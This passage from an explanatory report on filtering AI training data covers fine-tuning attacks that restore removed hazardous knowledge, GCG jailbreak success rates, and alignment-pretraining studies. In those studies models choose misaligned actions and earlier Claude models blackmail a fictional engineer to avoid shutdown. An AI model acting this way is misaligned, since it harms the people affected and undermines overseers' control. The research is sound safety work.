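These figures come from a single training run for each protein model and may not apply to chatbots. But Maiwald and colleagues made the same calculation for the language models of O'Brien and colleagues, and estimate that one full fine-tuning attack took about 10 hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of around $50. Anyone who already has the right data can therefore undo both safeguards cheaply.

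### Is suitable data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that an attacker's main difficulty is likely to be getting good data, not computing power. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their own attack used that ready-made collection, but someone seeking truly hazardous knowledge would have to assemble a new one, which the researchers think could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars.

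The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would spend, because it also paid for writing exam questions that an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues found the documents they removed largely by searching a public web dataset for listed terms, and an attacker could do the same more cheaply with a similar list. The researchers withheld the documents they had filtered out, which makes this a little harder but doesn't prevent it.

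The argument is stronger for knowledge that is scarce on the web, such as practical skills that specialists pass on in person. But an unfiltered model would not have learned much of that from a web crawl either, so the scarcity protects people more than the filter does. Filtering makes the most difference when the material is public but scattered, and an attacker would need some expertise to recognise which parts matter. O'Brien and colleagues leave to later research how much work it would take to collect such material, and how well a rough collection would serve for fine-tuning.

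Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. They conclude that developers or governments may need to restrict access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Their experiments give some support to restricting data. When a filter removed only some virus families from the training data, the model became worse mainly at those families, which suggests that it could not easily infer them from the rest.

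Expertise in machine learning is also a barrier, but only one person has to overcome it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that some have shared models altered specifically for harmful uses. Once someone has restored the dangerous knowledge to a filtered model and uploaded it, everyone else can download it without needing data, computing power or expertise of their own. Tamper resistance delays the first such upload and may discourage people acting alone, but it has no effect after that upload.

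### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied data removal to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of its earlier Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. As the company scaled up this training, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

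*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, the company removed both and kept the general programming material. K3.1 Pro started from K3, whose original training data the company could no longer change, so this was not pretraining data filtering in the strict sense.

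Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Moonshot ran the same test on a version trained without the removal, on K3 and on a model from its rival DeepSeek. The scores below come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

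| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, after further training had raised it by 57.2, so the released model kept 83% of the gain. The drop may be partly due to chance, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21, as the last column shows. If there were 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differed by two tasks, which could easily happen by chance.

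Moonshot's case for releasing K3.1 Pro allows that the model may be good at hacking. The company wanted to avoid making an open-weight model the most capable hacking tool available, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that outsiders cannot check a comparison based on a company's internal test.

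K3's record suggests that refusals would add little protection. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Moonshot's figures don't show why removing the data had so little effect. One possible reason is that K3 had probably learned a good deal about security during its original training. Another is that the test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it has to reason from them more than remember. In this respect the test resembles the experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract in the prompt.

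The most general explanation is that hacking consists of ordinary programming skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it goes wrong, work out what the computer's memory contains at that point, and try again when an attempt fails. A programmer fixing a bug does nearly all of this. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few thousand documents, most of which a filter can remove, but practice at debugging is spread across millions of pages and training tasks that never mention security. Rathi and Radford make a related point about their classifier, which finds text about a subject but can miss text that builds the same ability without mentioning that subject.

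Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, with offensive hacking and defensive security as their example. They also mention an experiment in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so other developers face the same difficulty as Moonshot. Moonshot would probably have had to remove ordinary programming data to weaken K3.1 Pro much further. The company reports that the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a percentage point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and this performance is much of the reason anyone would download it.

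## Toxic language and the model's ability to refuse

Toxic language, like hacking, is hard to filter out of a model because it is built from ordinary material. Some researchers also argue that filtering out toxic text can backfire, because a model learns to recognise abuse by seeing it, and post-training works better on a model that recognises what it should avoid.

### Producing toxic text and recognising it

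Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found a trade-off in an early large experiment, reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored the documents in the web dataset C4 with Perspective API, a toxicity detector, removed those that scored above a chosen threshold, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. The strictest threshold removed 39% of the data.

The filtered models produced toxic text less often in response to provocative prompts. But they were worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The models that identified it best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. A company that wants a model to moderate comments may therefore need different training data from one that wants a polite chatbot.

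Strict filtering also lowered the models' average score on general question answering by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of data may be responsible, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Removing the most toxic 5% of documents lowered the score by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic training data still does harm after a developer tries to make the model less toxic. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on about 20 billion tokens from C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

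The researchers then tried several ways to reduce toxicity. They added a line to the prompt telling the model to be respectful. They fine-tuned the models on example conversations, and in another test used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They also used steering, which shifts the model's internal activity, as it generates text, away from a direction associated with toxicity.

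Perspective API scored the models' responses to two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
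| Fine-tuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. Under steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share of the training data rose to 10%, and began to increase again above that share.

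The steering figures somewhat overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). DPO gives stronger evidence, because it left the two models with almost the same loss and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests.

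Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. If each concept i has a direction v of length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = the largest |v_i · v_j| among all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares its direction completely with another concept. At 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along another concept's direction, such as slang or anger. In a tiny model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, a pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it to the training data.

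They looked for the same effect in Olmo by training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads. These heads are small components that pass information between words. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 25% 4chan text. More heads also had highly accurate probes, which helps steering because steering acts only on the 30 most useful heads.

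The researchers did not run a control with the same amount of polite forum posts, so some of the benefit may have come from the variety that conversational text in general adds. A commercial model is also trained on hundreds of times more data, so the documents a filter misses might contain enough abuse to produce the same benefit.

The evidence that the 4chan text helped against deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues used GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, GCG succeeded on 46% of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80% of requests with both models.

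### Rewriting, refusals and tags

A developer who accepts that models need some exposure to harmful material does not have to leave the raw text in. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested ways of changing it instead. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on combinations of the following:

- **Rewritten text.** A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. It turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
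- **Refusals.** It turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why.
- **Moral lessons.** It then rewrote those dialogues as articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Harmfulness tags.** The researchers inserted a special token at random places in harmful documents, amounting to 5% of their length, so that the model would associate it with such text.

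The tags also allow a search method called SafeBeam. As the model writes, the software keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. This method uses the tag's probability to detect harmful text without showing users the tag.

The researchers gave all the models the same safety training, after which they looked about equally safe. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, and the one pretrained on ordinary web data complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Each row from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above.

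| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harmfulness tags added | about 8% | about −12 |

Maini and colleagues write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but their figures show it was the smallest of the four. The order in which the ingredients were added also matters, since a later one has less left to improve. The last figure probably depends on SafeBeam as well as the tags, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch SafeBeam off. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning was much less effective, with an attack success rate of about 30%.

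Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Safety training then shows the model some harmful requests to refuse, but it has little background for judging new ones. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Keeping only documents with a score of 0 also removes a lot of history and news, so the filtered model may have been less safe because it understood less. The five-point difference is also small enough that training both models again might change it.

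A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, is consistent with this result. They trained models on safe text only, adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, the model that never received the additions was the least safe, and those that received them after 20% or 60% were the safest. This shows that replacing harmful text works better than only deleting it, but not that deleting is worse than doing nothing, because no model in the comparison was trained on unfiltered data.

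O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. They also found that prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still make the filtered models behave badly.

### Does filtering work only for knowledge?

These findings seem to conflict with the success of O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter. The researchers suggest that the results differ because the filters target different things. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small subset of documents. A tendency, such as insulting people or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise facts, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. If this hypothesis is right, a model needs to see bad material in order to resist it only when that material concerns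 a tendency.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment offers some support for filtering, since removing medical words from the training data made it easier to teach their model to refuse health questions. They point out that the model relied on noticing unfamiliar words, which would not work for toxicity because a model trained without toxic documents has still seen nearly all the words in an insult, though not used that way.

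Image generators loosely fit this pattern. In the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering helped with nudity and violence, which have a recognisable appearance, but had no clear effect on hate or self-harm.

Other evidence fits less well. Rathi and Radford's document filter made it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse, so filtering out knowledge can interfere with refusals too. Hacking also falls between the two categories because it is partly knowledge and partly general skill.

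Another difference is that the biology studies tested whether a model could answer correctly, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it would comply. A model that complied with a request about a virus but gave a wrong answer would look safe on the first test and unsafe on the second.

Two findings would count strongly against the hypothesis. The first would be that filtering toxic text out of the training data left a model less toxic than an unfiltered one after the same post-training and attacks. The second would be that filtering out dangerous knowledge made a model easier to exploit for dangerous information, because it could no longer recognise dangerous requests. The clearest test, which none of the studies discussed here ran, would remove a body of knowledge from one copy of a dataset and a tendency from another, then train a model on each copy in the same way and subject both to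 the same attacks.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

Filtering did reduce a tendency in one experiment. Web data contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, from science fiction to safety research. A model that answers as "an AI assistant" might draw on them to predict how such an assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment, and in *Alignment Pretraining* they tested it on four models with 6.9 billion parameters.

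One model was trained on ordinary web data. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. In total, this removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well.

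The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model. The researchers had written thousands of documents to match each scenario drawn from articles, but none for those drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
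|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, so a simple version of the hypothesis, that filtering never helps with tendencies, is wrong. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones and required far less change to the data.

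The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 51% could reflect guessing as easily as a preference for misconduct. The stories of misbehaving AI also had no effect on results in the textbook scenarios.

After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. Training on the good examples lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to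 4 percentage points.

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used about 340 million tokens of the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason, without any safety training. Results on the original scenarios followed the expected order, but the differences were smaller.

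The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. In agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of either kind might make those failures more noticeable to the model during later training. OpenAI tested only the effect of adding documents, so it did not check whether the benefit of filtering would persist in a larger model.

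Anthropic had more success training on its own documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. It concludes that safety training had not covered such situations well, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Training on fictional stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

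The two companies used different documents and different later training, and either difference could explain why their results differ. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two open-weight models, each with 32 billion parameters, on documents explaining a set of rules and then on conversations that followed those rules. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much.

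## What text filters remove by mistake

Filters aimed at toxic or dangerous text also remove harmless pages, and they affect some subjects and groups of people more than others. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of those subjects and of how those groups write. Image filters have the same problem. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed more pictures of women than of men, and filtering out pictures of children changed how models drew mothers.

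### The C4 blocklist

The original example is C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. They discarded every page that contained any word on a public blocklist, which was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A single use of "sex" was enough to remove a page, whatever its subject. Advertisers' word lists also mistakenly keep advertisements off ordinary news pages.

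*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a textbook chapter is more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

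The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. Filters are especially likely to remove writing about sexual health because it needs many of the same words as pornography. Legal text has a similar problem. *Pile of Law* (2022), which describes a dataset of legal documents, notes that much of the dataset's offensive language comes from courts describing the facts of a case.

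The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage.

The researchers also estimated which variety of English each page used.

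| Variety of English | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These rates are rough because they come from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data, and tweets differ from web pages. Some of the listed words may themselves have led the model to classify a page as African American English.

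The blocklist also accounts for only part of the scarcity of African American English. The table's figures imply that it made up about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% after. The rest of the scarcity comes from the web itself or from C4's other filters, one of which kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English.

### Slurs, dialects and other languages

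Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists, partly because the offensiveness of a word depends on who uses it. Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves as a sign of solidarity. A classifier can take context into account, but it rarely has information about who wrote a text. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs against their own groups. Scores from Perspective API, a toxicity detector, matched their judgements poorly. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the judgements they made when they assumed the author was an outsider.

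Dialect can mislead a classifier even without slurs. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that use similar classifiers to screen requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter missed toxic prompts more often when they were in dialect.

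*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset, reports less bias in its developers' own toxicity classifier. When they ran it on Reddit comments from different countries, the share it flagged differed by less than 5% between any two countries. But this check could not reveal differences between dialects within a country. If the classifier flagged only a few per cent of comments overall, a gap of a few points could also mean it flagged one country's comments twice as often as another's.

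Many languages have no toxicity classifier. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open multilingual model, describes separate classifiers for nine languages, each used to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents. Because the share is fixed, this removes too much harmless text in languages where toxic pages are rare and leaves too much toxic text where they are common.

Filters not aimed at harmful content also add to the imbalance. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) matched websites to the places their owners mentioned and found that one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language sites from Eastern Asia as sites from Northern Europe, partly because the pages mixed languages or contained unfamiliar names. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that a model's ability to predict slang terms correlated with a quality filter's scores but not a toxicity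 filter's. Loosening only the toxicity filter might therefore bring back little of this language.

### Which groups lose most

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers use only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or start from pages that Reddit users recommended. Others discard text that looks unlike a high-quality sample, scores high on a toxicity classifier, contains listed words or comes from a banned site. Some involve people in building the dataset, and some refer only to an internal safety policy. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, described no strategy, and recent reports generally disclosed less than earlier ones.

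The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They located the names of people with Wikidata entries in these samples and measured how many mentions of each group each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" is their term for people of non-Western origin, including minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
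|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality (resembles Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality (resembles OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

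All five harm filters removed text about women most often, although the differences for Perspective API are negligible. Some of these removals were intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women. Others look like errors. The Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", and the C4 blocklist's included "dick", which is also a man's name.

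The effect on the balance of the dataset was small. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by calculation from the table, 21.2% after the C4 blocklist. The stricter quality filter would raise their share to 24.7%, because it removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Neither quality filter can replace a harm filter, because both kept a higher share of the sentences flagged by the other filters than of sentences in general. The test also covered only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about text written by ordinary members of these groups.

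*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), reports that the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they show which filter was responsible for a removal but not how often filters remove mentions of transgender people across the whole web.

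### What the discarded text is worth

Developers usually discard far more text for poor quality than for safety. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested whether this improves a model when computing power is plentiful but data is scarce. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five quality filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, repeating the data many times if necessary.

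The smallest model did better with most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. With enough training, a model of that size even gained from extra pages whose words were in random order. Those pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Filtering remains useful when computing power is limited. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only at about 10^30 calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This is a long extrapolation, because their biggest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection.

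The experiment tested quality filters, not safety filters. It measured how well models predicted ordinary text, without checking whether they became more toxic or dangerous, and it included no post-training. One of the three main test sets was C4 itself, so the results provide little information about the kinds of text the blocklist removes.

The findings still matter for safety filtering. A developer with plenty of data can replace each removed page, as Anthropic did by drawing its filtered dataset from a larger pool, but if every usable page is already in the dataset, filtering makes it smaller. The developer could probably make up the lost volume by repeating other pages. Even O'Brien and colleagues' strict biology filter removed less than a tenth of the documents, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which returns from repeating data diminished only after about four passes. But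 repetition would not replace a subject or dialect that the filter had almost eliminated.

Dropping quality filters would also make safety filtering harder. The English-language filter in the experiment kept only 28% of the tokens, so much of the raw collection is presumably in languages for which toxicity classifiers are poor or missing. And if large models can learn from scrambled pages, they may also learn more from the harmful pages a filter misses. Scarce data could therefore make both kinds of error more serious, since harmless pages removed by mistake would also be harder to replace.

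### Weighing the two errors

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a classifier's score p is an accurate probability that a page is harmful. Let H be the cost of keeping a harmful page and L the cost of losing a harmless one. Removing the page makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + H)

If keeping a harmful page is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, a filter should remove pages whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.001. Experiments can estimate how a threshold affects a model, but it takes a value judgement to decide how much worse medical answers a society should accept for a lower risk of misuse. The people who get the worse answers may not be the ones the filter protects.

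If pages in African American English make up only 0.1% of a dataset, losing one matters more than losing a page in standard English. If a classifier gives harmless text in a dialect higher harm scores, a uniform threshold is in effect stricter for that dialect.

Changing the threshold does not always help. Most scores from Dolma's classifier were close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 gave similar results. With such a classifier, people make the value judgement mainly when they choose which examples to label as toxic.

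Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge whether each of 500 sentences should be kept or removed, with the option of describing the harm of either choice. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged, including one about how to examine a wart. That figure is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students' reasons also conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

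### Four remedies

Narrower removal, such as filtering single tokens, keeps the harmless text around a harmful passage. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual words, so labelling every word may not be necessary. Token filtering suits technical subjects better than slurs, because the classifier still has to judge whether a slur is being used as an insult.

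Reweighting gives the examples that survive a filter more weight in training. OpenAI did this with images after filtering DALL·E 2's data. To offset the unequal removal rates in C4, each remaining page in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of a White-aligned one (0.938/0.58). But none of the remaining pages contains a listed word, so reweighting cannot restore the removed writing about sex or the removed uses of reclaimed slurs.

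Stranisci and colleagues recommend review by affected groups, which can expose mistakes that developers overlook. Members of a group can disagree about its language, however, so review will not always produce a single correct label. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than random and 1 means perfect agreement, annotators in a study by Chance and colleagues scored between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, though there were only 21 of them, recruited through AI research networks. Review is also expensive. The annotators received $45 for 100 short posts, and at that rate a single judgement on each of the 30 million pages the C4 blocklist removed would cost $13.5 million. Reviewing word lists, labels and samples of removed text is more realistic.

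**Rewriting**, as in *Safety Pretraining*, keeps a page's information but changes its wording. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared rewriting with deletion in small models trained on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic. Rewriting those sentences with a larger model slightly improved performance but reduced social bias surprisingly little, possibly because the larger model introduced its own style and biases. Deleting them reduced bias much more but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less. Rewriting also preserves dialect and reclaimed slurs poorly, because it changes the wording.

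## How advertising bodies define content unfit for advertisements

Advertisers use many of the same tools as developers who filter training data, including word lists and classifiers, and the tools make similar mistakes. A publisher loses money when an advertiser wrongly avoids its page, and an advertiser helps to fund harmful material when its advertisement appears beside it. In response, the industry wrote down what no advertiser should fund, so that buyers, platforms and publishers could work from the same definitions.

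### The search for a common list

In 2017 The Times of London reported that large brands' advertisements were appearing beside extremist videos on YouTube. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, according to the newspaper's count, which Rijo cites. Google apologised and tightened its rules, but advertisers still had no shared description of what they wanted to avoid. If a company asked several platforms to keep its advertisements away from violence, each could define violence differently.

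In *Brand safety and suitability*, Rakowitz, who led GARM for the WFA, compares online advertising before GARM to a supermarket where shoppers must eat from an unmarked tin. Rakowitz partly blames advertisers, who had pressed their agencies for unrealistically low prices, often available only on sites with fraudulent traffic or harmful content.

GARM published its framework in September 2020 with 11 categories and added misinformation in June 2022. *Explaining brand suitability* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the framework closely followed a list the American Association of Advertising Agencies had released in 2018. GARM consulted non-governmental organisations about the categories. Its members included YouTube, Facebook and other platforms that sell advertising space, and the verification firm Integral Ad Science (IAS) writes that it helped to develop the framework. Many of the companies that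 would have to apply the definitions therefore had a say in them. This made adoption easier but gave them a chance to avoid rules they would have struggled to meet.

### Twelve categories and four levels

The updated GARM framework covers sexual content; weapons; crime and human rights violations; death, injury or military conflict; online piracy; hate speech; obscenity; drugs, tobacco and alcohol; spam and malware; terrorism; debated social issues; and misinformation. Within each category, the level depends mainly on how the content treats the subject.

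| Level | Typical content | Can it carry advertisements? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Promotes the harm or shows it graphically | No |
| High risk | Glamorises the subject or shows it gratuitously | If the advertiser accepts high risk |
| Medium risk | Drama, breaking news and opinion articles | If the advertiser accepts medium risk |
| Low risk | Educational or scientific material and news features | If the advertiser accepts low risk |

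Mendu and colleagues made a similar distinction in training data between toxic pages, which promote a harm, and topical pages, which discuss it.

Rakowitz illustrates brand suitability with a campaign to support refugees, which might accept graphic coverage of war that a toilet-roll brand would avoid. An advertiser can also set different limits for different categories. In Rijo's example, an airline rejects high- and medium-risk material about death and injury but accepts all three risk tiers for online piracy. Its ads would not run with live footage of a crash, but they could still run with feature articles on aviation safety.

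If gunmen attack a market, a video praising them falls under the floor, which includes "promotion, incitement or advocacy of violence". A newspaper's report that evening and a television drama that re-enacts the attack are both medium risk. A feature about the survivors a year later is low risk. An advertiser that accepts only low-risk material would therefore help fund the feature but not the original report.

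The example is harder to classify when it includes pictures. The floor includes graphic depictions of wilful harm and live footage or photographs of military action. If the gunmen were soldiers and the evening report included film of the attack, the report would match the descriptions of both the floor and medium risk, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. Platforms are expected to report exceptions they make in the public interest, which leaves the decision to them. It is also unclear whether staged gore in the drama counts as a graphic depiction, because the rule on violence lacks the phrase "real or animated" that appears in the rule on sexual acts.

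The ban on war footage may not apply to an AI-generated picture, such as the one of the soldier, because it is not a photograph of a military action. The framework has no separate category for AI-generated material. Its high-risk description for spam and malware is about glamorising online piracy, which looks like a copying error.

### From a definition to a blocked bid

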